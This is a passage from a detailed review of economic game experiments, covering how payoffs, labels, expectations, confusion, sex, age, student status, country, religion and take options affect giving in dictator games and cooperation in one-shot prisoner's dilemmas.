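| **Group B** | 44 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 28% | 25 points |
| **Group C** | 72 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28% | 45 points |

Everyone in group A is mildly generous. In group B, a little over half the people seem to dislike having more than the recipient strongly enough to split the money evenly. In group C, most people are selfish, and a minority value the recipient's money above their own. A recipient would certainly get something from a dictator in group A and most likely nothing from one in group C.

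Suppose a new label raises mean giving to 33% in every group. In group A, each dictator may have given 50 cents more. In group B, the mean would rise by the same amount if only ten people switched from giving nothing to giving half, and in group C if only five switched from giving nothing to giving everything.

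## Pooled and controlled experiments: how often strangers cooperate in a single encounter

In most dictator games a dollar given is a dollar received, so averages from different experiments are roughly comparable. Prisoner's dilemmas vary much more. Their payoffs can take any values that satisfy T > R > P > S, so a player who cooperates may give up a little for the chance of a large gain, or a lot for the chance of a small one. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs.

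David Sally's 1995 review, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, covers 37 studies from 1958 to 1992. Cooperation averaged 47.4% and ranged from 5% to 96.9%. The average is a poor guide to single encounters because most of the games were probably repeated. Balliet, Spadaro and colleagues, who built a database of cooperation experiments, report that most early researchers had people play repeatedly, and that one-shot games became much more common only from the 1990s. Players could also talk in some of Sally's games, which tends to raise cooperation.

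### Risk, temptation and efficiency

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants to find out which features of the payoffs matter. She used three indices:

RISK = (P − S) / P

TEMPT = (T − R) / T

EFF = (R − P) / R

RISK is the share of P that a player gives up by cooperating with a defector. TEMPT is the share of T that she gives up by cooperating with a cooperator. EFF, short for efficiency, is the share of R that each player loses if both defect instead of cooperating.

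In the doubled dilemma that Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues used, T is 30 cents, R is 20, P is 10 and S is 0. RISK is 10/10 = 1, because someone who cooperates with a defector ends up with nothing. TEMPT is 10/30 = 1/3, and EFF is 10/20 = 1/2. Paying in dollars instead of cents would leave all three ratios unchanged, but adding a fixed sum to every payoff would change them. If a player mentally adds a 10-cent participation fee to her earnings, for example, RISK falls from 1 to 1/2.

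Mengel found that RISK best explained the differences between one-shot games, while TEMPT best explained those between games with a fixed number of rounds. (RISK also affected how women's cooperation compared with men's.) But some of her one-shot games were not strictly prisoner's dilemmas. Gächter, Lee and colleagues reanalysed her data in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), dropping the games that did not meet both of the usual conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The table gives the estimated change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, when one index rises from 0 to 1 and the other two stay the same. Standard errors are in brackets.

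| Games included | Number of games | RISK | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −25.5 (6.1) | +29.1 (8.9) |
| Meeting the first condition | 66 | −14.2 (7.4) | +36.0 (9.6) |
| Meeting both conditions | 36 | −4.5 (12.3) | +30.1 (14.9) |
| Meeting the first but not the second | 30 | −17.8 (10.5) | +44.3 (12.2) |

Seven games failed the first condition. S equalled P in some of them and exceeded it in two, so RISK was zero or negative. A player facing a defector in these games does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, so people cooperate more, as expected. Excluding these games nearly halves the estimated effect of RISK.

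In the 30 games that failed only the second condition, one cooperator and one defector together earn at least as much as two cooperators. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people who care about the total payoff may be content to be the lone cooperator in these games, especially when S is high and RISK is therefore low.

In the remaining 36 games, the estimated effect of RISK is close to zero, but with so few games the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one Mengel originally found. Her evidence for that effect came largely from games in which cooperation has a different meaning.

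### Changing only the payoffs

The pooled games also differed in their instructions, stakes and participants. Charness and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only R. Each of their 348 participants chose once between "A", which meant cooperating, and "B". T was always $7, P $2 and S $1. Cooperation rose from 23% when R was $3 to 34% at $4, 51% at $5 and 60% at $6.

However, raising R from $3 to $6 increases EFF from 0.33 to 0.67 and reduces TEMPT from 0.57 to 0.14, so either change could explain the increase. To separate their effects, Gächter and colleagues designed eight games that cover every combination of low and high values of the indices. All eight games meet both conditions.

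The researchers first had 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk play all eight games, without learning any results in between. They then had 1,609 other Mechanical Turk workers play one game each, about 200 per game. Participants chose between "A" and "B", and the computer randomly selected which letter meant cooperating. R was always 500 tokens, worth £5 or $5 in the first experiment and $2 in the second.

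| T | P | S | RISK | TEMPT | EFF | Students, all eight games | Online, all eight games | Online, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
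| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

RISK had no clear effect in any of the three groups. Gächter and colleagues think this is because RISK matters only to people who expect their partner to defect, and most of them want to defect anyway.

Among people who saw all eight games, an increase of 0.1 in TEMPT lowered cooperation by about 4 points for the students and 5 points for the online workers. It made almost no difference to people who played once. People may notice a large T only when they can compare it with a smaller one. Those who see the payoffs change may also feel that the experimenter expects them to react.

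EFF was the only index with a significant effect in all three groups. A 0.1 increase in EFF raised cooperation by 2.5 percentage points among the students, 1.5 among the online workers who played all eight games, and 1.8 among those who played only one. It was also the only index that clearly mattered in a preliminary experiment, in which 62 students played 15 games and cooperation ranged from 37% to 77%.

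Among people who played once, higher efficiency raised cooperation by 14 points in both comparisons with low temptation, but by only 3 and 0 points in the two with high temptation.

Gächter and colleagues kept RISK constant as a proportion of P, but P was twice as high in the low-efficiency games, so cooperating with a defector cost 220 or 360 tokens there, compared with 110 or 180 in the high-efficiency games. Players who think in absolute amounts may have been reacting to the larger loss. But raising the loss from 220 to 360 tokens within the low-efficiency games had no consistent effect on cooperation among people who played once (47% and 50% in one pair of games, 56% and 53% in the other).

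Two thirds of the students who played all eight games switched between cooperating and defecting at least once, while a quarter always defected and 8% always cooperated. Some of the switching looks like noise, since 30% of the students cooperated in at least one low-efficiency game but defected in the matching high-efficiency one.

### Sixty years of American experiments

An older measure combines all four payoffs:

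K = (R − P) / (T − S)

K is the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the whole range of payoffs. It is 1/3 in the doubled dilemma and runs from 0.13 to 0.59 in the eight games above. Across all their groups, Gächter and colleagues found that cooperation rose by about 3 points for each increase of 0.1 in K.

*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) pooled 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants, and took K into account. It found that cooperation had increased slightly, although many people believe it has declined. For a cooperation rate near 50%, the estimated increase is about 9 percentage points over the 61 years. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a steeper rise in 254 studies from 1999 to 2019.

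The American average is no better than Sally's as a benchmark for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, because it includes repeated games and public goods games. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides among everyone. Where players could cooperate partially, the "cooperation rate" is the average share they contributed, not the share of people who cooperated.

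The study's statistical appendix, *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States*, shows which differences in design mattered. At cooperation rates near 50%, letting players communicate was associated with about 13 percentage points more cooperation. Repeated games had rates about 3 points lower than one-shot games, a difference that may be due to chance, and hypothetical payment made no significant difference. An increase of 0.4 in K was associated with about 4 points more cooperation, compared with 12 points in the experiments by Gächter and colleagues. A weaker relationship would be expected because the studies differ in so much besides the payoffs.

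### What players expect

In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, players who guessed that more of the others had cooperated were much more likely to have cooperated themselves. Among those who guessed that less than 10% of the others had cooperated, 4% had done so themselves. The rate was 52% among those who guessed between 50% and 60%, and all 12 people who guessed 90% or more had cooperated.

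Some players in the same figures don't fit this pattern. About a fifth of the cooperators thought fewer than half of the others had cooperated. They may have been altruists who would help even a likely defector. About a quarter of the defectors thought at least half had cooperated, so they may simply have been selfish.

Some players may have projected their own choices onto others, or made a guess that justified what they did. Charness and colleagues therefore described the games to 199 people who had not played and asked them to guess the cooperation rates. Their average guess rose from 46% when R was $3 to 63% when it was $6, so people can anticipate the effect of the payoffs even when they have no choice of their own to project. Among the players, though, cooperators guessed about 25 points higher than defectors, even after the researchers adjusted for R. Projection could explain a good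 part of that gap.

Gächter and colleagues asked participants how likely their partner was to cooperate, either just before or just after they chose. Participants were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate for each 10-point increase in their confidence that their partner would. But expectations explained little of the efficiency effect. Among people who played once, raising EFF from 0 to 1 would raise the expected chance that the partner cooperates by 0.048, and raising that expectation from 0 to 1 raises a participant's own chance of cooperating by 0.565. Multiplying the two gives 0.027, about 15% of the total effect of 0.179. The corresponding figure for students was 37%. This calculation makes the strong assumption that nothing else influences both what people expect and what they choose.

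An all-or-nothing choice can also hide the connection between players' expectations and their choices. Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had German students play with ten partners at once. When 48 of them had to make the same choice for all ten, their expectations correlated only weakly with what they did (0.14, which could be chance). Among another 49, who could choose how many times to cooperate, the correlation was 0.40. Asking for a prediction may affect behaviour too. Heuer and Orland cite an experiment by Rachel Croson in which players who first had to predict their partner's choice cooperated about 30% less.

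In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), nearly half of 236 online participants expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves, while about a quarter expected defection and defected. Roughly 10% to 20% expected cooperation but defected, and a similar share expected defection but cooperated. The participants had just played ten rounds of a public goods game and believed their new partner came from the same group, so they had more basis for predicting the partner's choice than strangers in a true single encounter would.

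### Cooperation by mistake

Some people may cooperate because they do not realize that defecting pays more. Researchers have debated this mostly in studies of public goods games. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) makes a strong case for this explanation. Most participants showed signs of misunderstanding the payoffs when they played with computerized group members or answered direct questions, and most said they wanted to make as much money as possible.

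Wang and four co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They made participants pass a ten-question quiz with feedback, after which only 2.5% misunderstood the game in one experiment and 4% in another. To test understanding, they told participants how much the rest of the group had contributed and asked how much a person should contribute to maximize her own benefit (the correct answer is nothing).

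As Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, 74% of the participants in the second experiment failed a different question. It asked whether the amount that maximizes a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but people who think their own contribution can influence the others might say that it does. That belief would give them a selfish reason to cooperate, and the first question cannot detect it. Strømland and colleagues also cite a much larger study of 2,042 people, in which about 40% failed a question similar to Wang's even after passing a quiz.

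Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so they could not show that their quiz caused the drop in confusion. People's own reports that they understood are even weaker evidence, because confused people may not know that they are confused. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), for example, only 2.8% of participants said that they had not fully understood the task. Higher returns from the shared pot did not raise contributions in that study, so the efficiency effect found in the prisoner's dilemma may not extend to groups.

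A two-person game with two options should be easier to understand. Charness and colleagues found that, after adjusting for expectations, participants with higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, cooperated more, by about 2.7 points for every 100 points on the test. If cooperation were mostly a mistake, higher scorers should have cooperated less. Participants in the experiments by Gächter and colleagues also had to answer eight questions about the payoffs before choosing.

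In their second experiment, however, among people who played once, cooperation was 31 percentage points lower when the cooperative option was called "B" than when it was called "A", or very roughly 40% against 70%. At least 31% of these people would therefore have made the opposite choice if the letters had been swapped. The labels, which are supposed to be neutral, had a far larger effect than any payoff the researchers varied.

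Perhaps many participants saw "A" as the obvious choice, expected their partner to pick it, and wanted to do the same. This would make sense if they disliked inequality, because players who do face a coordination problem. Participants did expect 55 points less cooperation when the cooperative option was called "B", and the effect of the letter on their choices disappeared once the researchers adjusted for these expectations. But participants reported their expectations by rating how likely their partner was to choose "A", so somebody who clicked "A" and then gave a high number without thinking about the payoffs would produce the same pattern. The example in the instructions may have encouraged this, because "A" was the cooperative option there.

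The letter did not noticeably affect the choices of people who played all eight games, although they too thought their partners favoured "A". That makes inattention the more likely explanation for at least part of the effect.

Inattention of this kind pulls cooperation rates towards 50%. Suppose 31% of participants always choose "A", and "A" is the cooperative option half the time. If 35% of the others cooperate, the overall rate will be about 40%.

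### Comparing "transfer" with "A" and "B"

Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues found a rate of 35% with "transfer", but how this compares with the rates for "A" and "B" depends on which experiment one picks.

When Charness and colleagues set R at $4, EFF was 0.5 and K was 1/3, the same values as in the doubled dilemma, and 34% cooperated. On that comparison, the word "transfer" makes no difference. The fourth game in the table above has payoffs fairly similar to the doubled dilemma's, and its online participants came from the same marketplace. Of those who played it once, 53% cooperated, which would suggest that "transfer" lowers cooperation by 18 points.

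Both conclusions are uncertain. Players in the doubled dilemma could earn at most 30 cents, compared with $3.20 in the fourth game and $7 in the experiment by Charness and colleagues. They had also just decided whether to tell a white lie, and read a rule about doubling transfers, whereas the other players saw a table of payoffs. Charness and colleagues always labeled cooperation "A", which may have raised the cooperation rates in their experiment. Some online participants who chose between letters may have paid little attention to the payoffs.

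Cooperation rates can differ just as much when the labels stay the same. In the fourth game, the rate was 38% among students, 40% among online workers who played all eight games and 53% among those who played once, though the choices were always labeled "A" and "B". Croson found 55% cooperation, while Heuer and Orland later used the same payoffs and found 75% among students who had to make one choice for all ten partners. To isolate the effect of a word, researchers have to randomly assign people from one pool to different labels and keep the payoffs, stakes and other instructions the same.

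## Differences by sex, age, student status and country

Researchers can randomly assign people to a label for the game, but not to a sex, an age or a country. If women give more than men in an experiment, the cause may be their sex or something that goes with it, such as who volunteered or which version of the game they played. Most of the differences are also small, so an experiment with a hundred or so participants can easily miss or exaggerate them.

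### Women and men as dictators

*Are women more generous than men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2021) collected the individual decisions of 15,016 dictators from 53 papers. It included only games with real, unearned money in which the recipient got exactly the amount given and the dictator could not take money from the recipient. When the recipient was another person, men gave 27% of the endowment and women gave 2.3 percentage points more, or roughly a tenth more than men. When the recipient was a charity, men gave 42% and women gave 10.9 points more, or roughly a quarter more than men. One of the charity studies let dictators give only everything or nothing, and excluding it reduces the charity gap to 8 points.

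Bilén and colleagues suggest that giving to a charity may depend more on empathy, while dictators who face a stranger are mostly deciding how far to depart from an even split. But both men and women give more to charities than to strangers, which leaves more room for a gap between the sexes. If the gap is measured as a share of the average gift and the all-or-nothing study is left out, it is about 9% for strangers and 20% for charities, and the evidence that the gap depends on the recipient is weaker. Being watched by the experimenter doesn't seem to explain the difference between the sexes, because it was about the same in experiments that hid individual choices from the experimenter.

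The gap also varies between experiments. Across experiments where the recipients are strangers, the true gap has an estimated standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution, men are more generous than women in about a quarter of these experiments.

Engel had earlier put the difference at 5.8 points, using results reported in papers. Such an estimate can be too high because researchers may be more likely to mention a sex difference when they find one. Bilén and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for the raw data, including data from papers that never compared the sexes. They found no statistical sign of publication bias, and the gap was no larger in papers with gender in the title. However, they didn't search systematically for unpublished papers.

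Unequal samples can also inflate the difference. In these data, women give 4.8 points more than men on average, or 4.0 points more after adjusting for the type of recipient. The drop implies that women were about 4 percentage points more likely than men to be in a charity experiment, where both sexes give more.

Most single experiments are too small to detect a gap of 2.3 points. The median paper with strangers as recipients had 130 dictators, which gives a 9% chance of detecting a gap of that size as statistically significant. An 80% chance would require about 3,224 dictators, and according to the *Supplementary Online Material* by Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, none of the papers met that standard. With 65 women and 65 men, a difference must reach about 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. So if the true gap is 2.3 points, any significant difference found in a study of this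 size is more than three times too large.

In the experiment by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues, women gave 1.74 cents more than men out of 20, after adjusting for age and education. This difference of 8.7 percentage points is nearly four times the pooled estimate. The study was larger than most, with 697 dictators, but a reader who knew only this result would still expect too large a sex difference in the next experiment.

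Doñate-Buendía, García-Gallego and Petrović (2022) later found a difference in the same direction in *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game*. Across the 136 versions of the game they analysed, women were significantly more generous than men, even after controlling for other features of the experiments.

Some researchers have suspected that the difference exists only among students. Cappelen, Nygaard and colleagues (2015) found it in a student sample but not in a representative one. In *Gender differences in altruism on mechanical turk* (2018), Brañas-Garza, Capraro and Rascón-Ramírez pooled more than 3,500 decisions by American online workers and again found that women gave more. This is evidence against the suspicion, although online workers aren't a representative sample either. A study with a representative sample of ordinary size could also miss a gap of 2 points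 by chance.

### When giving becomes cheaper

All these comparisons use a multiplier of 1. In *Which Is the Fair Sex?*, Andreoni and Vesterlund (2001) varied the multiplier, which changed the price of giving. Women gave more than men when giving was expensive, and men gave more when it was cheap. Men were also more likely to be completely selfish or completely selfless, while women tended to share evenly.

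A mix of types like this can produce the reversal. Suppose that every woman wants an even split, while 40% of men care only about the total and the other 60% only about themselves. With $10 and a multiplier of m, an even split requires a gift of 10/(1 + m) dollars:

| Multiplier | Women give | Men give on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $6.67 | $0 |
| 2 | $3.33 | $4.00 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $4.00 |

A multiplier of 1/2 means that giving shrinks the total, so the men who care about the total keep everything. At 2 or 3, they give everything away, while the women can reach an even split with a smaller gift. The multiplier therefore affects which sex looks more generous, even though preferences stay the same.

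The procedure also matters. Andreoni and Vesterlund used the interactive procedure, in which people's giving can depend on how much they expect to receive, and men and women may expect different amounts. When a later experiment gave both sexes the same expectations, men and women gave equal amounts at every price.

Grech, Halten, Hoeppner and Nax (2020) compared the procedures directly in a representative American sample. Women were more generous under the interactive procedure and men under the standard one, so a study using only one procedure could have found a sex difference in either direction. The pooled estimate of 2.3 points from Bilén and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it also includes experiments in which people played both roles.

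Comparisons of other groups can also mix up differences between people with differences in procedure. Fisman and colleagues (2015) compared members of an American elite with other Americans, but the elite had played the interactive game and the others had played the standard one. Nax and colleagues (2020) ran both games with both kinds of people and found that the elite gave less only in the interactive game, and only at multipliers below 2.

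### Women and men in the prisoner's dilemma

Mengel found no average difference in cooperation between the sexes across the prisoner's dilemmas she pooled. Her RISK variable measures what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Women cooperated more than the average man when RISK was low and less when it was high.

Capraro (2018), in *Women are slightly more cooperative than men*, pooled all 31 one-shot experiments that his research group had run since 2013, with 7,322 American online workers. On average, women transferred 49.7% of their endowment and men 45.2%. These are average shares rather than cooperation rates, because some of the experiments allowed partial transfers. Estimates from single experiments ranged from 18 points higher for men to 22 points higher for women, which helps explain why earlier, smaller studies disagreed.

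The table shows how much more women gave or cooperated than men, in percentage points. The figures from Gächter and colleagues come from regressions that adjust for age, income and other characteristics.

| Game and participants | Source | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, strangers | Bilén and colleagues | +2.3 | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| Dictator game, charities | Bilén and colleagues | +10.9 | 7.6 to 14.2 |
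| Dilemma, 31 online experiments | Capraro | +3.6 | 1.5 to 5.7 |
| Dilemma, online, one game | Gächter and colleagues | +0.1 | −4.6 to 4.8 |
| Dilemma, online, eight games | Gächter and colleagues | +9.4 | −3.3 to 22.1 |
| Dilemma, students, eight games | Gächter and colleagues | +1.4 | −9.8 to 12.6 |

The 1,601 people in the one-game experiment showed practically no difference, but Capraro's estimate is well within the interval. Careless answers may also have hidden a small gap. The label effect in that experiment suggests that 31% of participants picked "A" regardless of what it meant. If so, a true gap of 4 points among the rest would have shrunk to less than 3 points overall.

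Women gave clearly more than men in the dictator game run by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues, but no demographic variable predicted cooperation in the study. The sexes may still differ in cooperation. With 515 players, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way, so the study could not reliably have detected a gap of 4 points.

Capraro's result is harder to reconcile with Mengel's. When players transfer all or none of their endowment, RISK is 1, the highest value it can take without negative payoffs, so Mengel's pattern implies that women should cooperate less than men, but in Capraro's data they cooperated more. One possible reason is that Capraro's participants were risking only 10 to 50 cents. Another is that some of Mengel's low-RISK games were not strictly prisoner's dilemmas, so women's greater cooperation in them may be weak evidence of how they behave in games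 that are. An experiment that varied RISK at larger stakes, with a few thousand men and women, could distinguish between these explanations.

### Age

In the corrected version of Engel's regression, which also controls for the dictator procedure, old people gave 33.5 points more than the comparison group, middle-aged people gave about the same, and children gave 10.5 points less. An increase of 33.5 points would more than double mean giving. It is hard to attribute all of that to age, because experimenters recruit old people in different places and ways, and the regression controls for only some of these differences.

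Comparing people within a single experiment avoids part of the problem, because they all read the same instructions. Among the dictators studied by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues, each additional year of age went with about 0.03 cents more giving. A 65-year-old would thus give 1.2 cents more than a 25-year-old out of 20, or 6 points. The estimate only just reached statistical significance, and pensioners who do small paid tasks online may be unusual. (Education made no clear difference in that experiment.)

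Older people sometimes cooperate more in the dilemma too. Among the online workers who played all eight games in the study by Gächter and colleagues, cooperation rose by about 6 points per decade of age, though the evidence was weak. Older workers also expected more cooperation from their partners. After adjusting for these expectations, the age difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Among the much larger group who played only one game, the age difference was about 1 point per decade and again not distinguishable from zero.

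Neither kind of comparison can separate the effects of growing older from those of belonging to an earlier generation. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people for decades or repeat the same experiment with people born at different times.

### Students

Students give and cooperate less than other people in most available comparisons. In the corrected regression, student dictators gave 12 points less. *Taking games* reports that students also take more than non-students when the recipient holds the money at the start.

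In the prisoner's dilemma, the students in Gächter and colleagues' study cooperated in an average of 2.96 of the eight games (37%), and the online workers in 3.91 (49%), again a gap of about 12 points. The payoffs and instructions were almost identical, but the two groups also differed in age and income.

24% of the online workers dropped out, compared with 2% of the students. If the people who left were less cooperative than those who stayed, dropout explains some of the gap in cooperation. It could explain the whole gap only if all 39 online dropouts would have defected in every game.

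A bigger worry is that some online workers may have chosen carelessly, which would pull their cooperation rate towards 50%. Of the online workers, 13% cooperated in all eight games and 17% defected in all eight, compared with 8% and 25% of the students. Carelessness can't easily explain the larger share of consistent cooperators, because someone choosing at random would cooperate in all eight games only once in 256 attempts.

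What students study may matter as well. Business and economics students cooperated about 10 points less than other students, though with some 150 students this could be chance. They also expected about 8 points less cooperation from their partners. *Social preferences across different populations*, which compares countries, pooled dictator games and found that giving was 3 to 6 points lower in experiments with only economics students, depending on the other variables in the regression. Less generous people may be more likely to choose economics, so these differences, even if real, don't show that economics courses make people selfish.

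In the small student sample, those who placed themselves on the political left cooperated 23 points more than those who chose neither side, and those on the right cooperated 18 points more. Among the larger sample of 1,601 online workers who played one game, the differences were 6 and 3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Politics may matter more among students at Nottingham, but a researcher who tests a dozen characteristics will often find one that seems important by chance. If the published paper reports only that one, readers can't tell how many others showed no clear difference.

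### Countries

In *Social preferences across different populations*, Cochard, Le Gallo and two co-authors pooled 144 dictator game results from 30 countries. They included only anonymous games with at least $4 of real money and at least eight possible choices. Mean giving ranged from 6% to 47%, and was lower in more economically developed countries. The table shows the mean giving their regressions predict at the lowest and highest values of each measure of development.

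| Measure | Least developed | Most developed |
|---|---|---|
| Income, human development and poverty combined | 36% | 21% |
| Share of people with a bank account | 39% | 24% |
| Ease of doing business | 38% | 23% |

Much of this gap may come from who took part. Laboratory experiments were more common in rich countries, and all but one of them used students. When the researchers also adjusted for whether an experiment took place in a laboratory, the effect of the combined measure fell by nearly half, reducing the predicted gap from 16 points to about 9. The remaining effect was still statistically significant and may reflect national differences, or other differences between a university laboratory and a village that the regression didn't include.

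Differences between countries almost disappear in Engel's corrected regression, which adjusts for student status and many features of the design. Dictators in developing countries gave 0.5 points less than others, and members of indigenous societies gave 0.1 points less. However, *Taking games* reports that people outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, left more money to recipients. Cochard and his co-authors found a difference in the same direction, but the *Taking games* result may have the same weakness as theirs if poorer countries contributed fewer student samples.

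Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran dictator and ultimatum games in small-scale societies instead of university laboratories. Cochard and his co-authors report that offers were higher in the societies with more exposure to markets. This seems to contradict the finding that people in richer countries give less, since richer countries usually have more developed markets.

Both results could be true. In a small-scale society, people who often trade with strangers may be more willing to share with an anonymous one. Comparisons across countries often use students in rich countries and a broader mix of people in poor ones. If students give less everywhere, rich countries will look less generous even if their non-students share more. A fairer test would recruit students and non-students in every country and have them all play the same game.

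The pooled American and Chinese studies described earlier track changes in cooperation within each country and do not compare the two. Gächter and colleagues' two samples cannot provide that comparison either, because their students and online workers differed in many ways besides country.

### Religion

*Divine Prosociality* (Ruberto, 2024) pooled 39 dictator experiments with 11,724 people. Religious participants gave 33.0% on average and the others 28.6%. But in 19 of the experiments, the "religious" group consisted of people whom the researchers had primed with religious words or images, so the gap combines the effect of priming with any lasting difference between believers and non-believers.

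The other 20 experiments relied on what people said about their faith or their attendance at services. In these, believers gave 0.248 standard deviations more than non-believers (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.464), or about 6 points if the standard deviation is 25 points. The results varied so much that, if the true differences are again assumed to be normally distributed, the true difference would favour non-believers in about three experiments out of ten. Faith may encourage generosity, or generous people may be drawn to religion. Believers might also be older on average, or more likely to be women, in which case the differences by religion, age and sex would partly overlap.

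## Experiments that change the options or the audience

A dictator may give out of altruism, because keeping everything looks greedy, or because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Comparisons between groups treat a larger gift as a sign of more altruism, so they don't separate these motives. To test for the other motives, researchers have changed what dictators can do with the money, who learns about their decision, and what the dictators know about its consequences.

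### Adding an option to take

In the baseline version of List's experiment, dictators could only keep or share their extra $5, and 17 of 24 students at the University of Maryland gave something. About a quarter gave $2.50, which left both people with $7.50. Among 46 other students who could also take $1 from the recipient, 16 gave something. The peak at $2.50 disappeared, as Capraro and colleagues note, and the most common choice was to neither give nor take. Only about 20% took the dollar. A third group of 50 students could take up to $5. Five of them gave something, and at least half took $4.50 or more.

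These results are hard to reconcile with outcome-based preferences. A dictator with such preferences ranks the possible divisions of the money and picks the best one available. Suppose she prefers $7.50 each to keeping $10 while the other person has $5. Adding an option that gives her $11 and the other person $4 doesn't change that preference. She might like the new option best, but she has no reason to switch from giving $2.50 to giving nothing. A take option should therefore never increase the number of people who give nothing.

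The usual formulas imply a stronger prediction. Someone who gives because she values the other person's money, or because she dislikes having more than the other person, would never take, since taking moves the division further from the one she wants. Allowing people to take should therefore leave the share of givers at 71%. It fell to 35%, which clearly contradicts the formulas. The evidence against outcome-based preferences in general is weaker, because it rests on a rise from 29% to about 46% in the share who transferred nothing, and with samples this small that rise could be due to chance.

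A replication by Drouvelis (2023), *Dictator giving and taking*, provides better evidence. It ran the same three versions with 165 dictators at the University of Botswana, who each held an extra 10 pula (a little under $1). When dictators could also take 1 pula, the share who gave nothing rose by nearly 20 points, from about 8%. The two groups compared had 53 dictators each, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

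*Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the take option reduces giving by changing people's view of who owns the money. When nobody has earned the money, a dictator who may take from the recipient might conclude that the whole sum is hers. The experiment ran online with 430 dictators from the general adult population of Denmark. In half of the groups, each player first earned 150 kroner (about $25) by counting coloured cells in a grid. Whether or not the players had worked, the researchers then provisionally allocated 200 kroner to the dictator and 100 to the recipient. Equal pay for equal work should have made it clear that each player had a claim to half, but the take option reduced giving just as much as in the groups that had not worked. The drop was also similar for men and women and across ages and levels of education.

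The table shows the mean transfer as a share of the dictator's extra money. It is negative where dictators took more than they gave.

| Experiment | Most she could take | Dictators | Gave something | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, United States | Nothing | 24 | 71% | 27% |
| | $1 | 46 | 35% | 7% |
| | $5 | 50 | 10% | −50% |
| | $5, after work | 47 | 6% | −20% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, Denmark | Nothing | 111 | 74% | 29% |
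| | 100 kroner | 109 | 34% | −21% |
| | Nothing, after work | 106 | 71% | 31% |
| | 100 kroner, after work | 104 | 36% | −24% |
| Drouvelis, Botswana | Nothing | 53 | 92% | 45% |
| | 1 pula | 53 | 64% | 27% |
| | 10 pula | 59 | 64% | 13% |

Giving fell in all three countries, but by much less in Botswana, where 64% still gave when they could have taken 10 pula. Drouvelis suggests this may reflect *botho*, a Tswana ideal of treating the whole community as an extended family, though the experiment did not test that idea.

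Work had a different effect in Maryland, where both players spent 30 minutes sorting mail. Dictators earned $10 for this and recipients earned $5. Two thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took money, and 13 of 47 took some. Most dictators seem to have respected each person's earnings, even though they had been paid twice as much as the recipients for the same work.

Nicholas Bardsley's experiments, published in 2008, predate List's. In one comparison, dictators had £10 and recipients £5. Some dictators could only give, while others could only take, up to £3. According to Engelmann and Strobel, about 55% gave in the first game, but only about 15% took nothing in the second. Someone willing to give a stranger money should also refuse to take the stranger's money, so at least 55% should have taken nothing.

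Engelmann and Strobel point out that about 45% made the most selfish choice in both games. The inconsistency came mainly from people who chose something in between. These people may judge fairness by the range of choices, so giving a little seems reasonable when they can only give, and taking a little seems reasonable when they can only take.

They also offer an explanation that depends only on outcomes. Some people may especially value an exactly equal split. In List's baseline, an equal split costs the dictator $2.50 compared with her most selfish choice. The cost rises to $3.50 when she can take $1 and to $7.50 when she can take $5, which may be more than equality is worth to her. This could explain why some givers became takers, but not why more people in Botswana gave nothing, because anyone who gave up on equality because of its higher cost should have taken the extra pula.

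Engel's pooled regression linked take options with 6.7 points more giving, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, recoded the experiments and found that take options significantly reduced giving. Grech and colleagues also estimated a reduction, of 6.5 points, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their variable records whether the dictator "may take rather than give". That description also fits take frames, which leave the possible outcomes unchanged. If the variable mixes take frames with real take options, it may understate the effect of the latter.

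### Paying to leave the game

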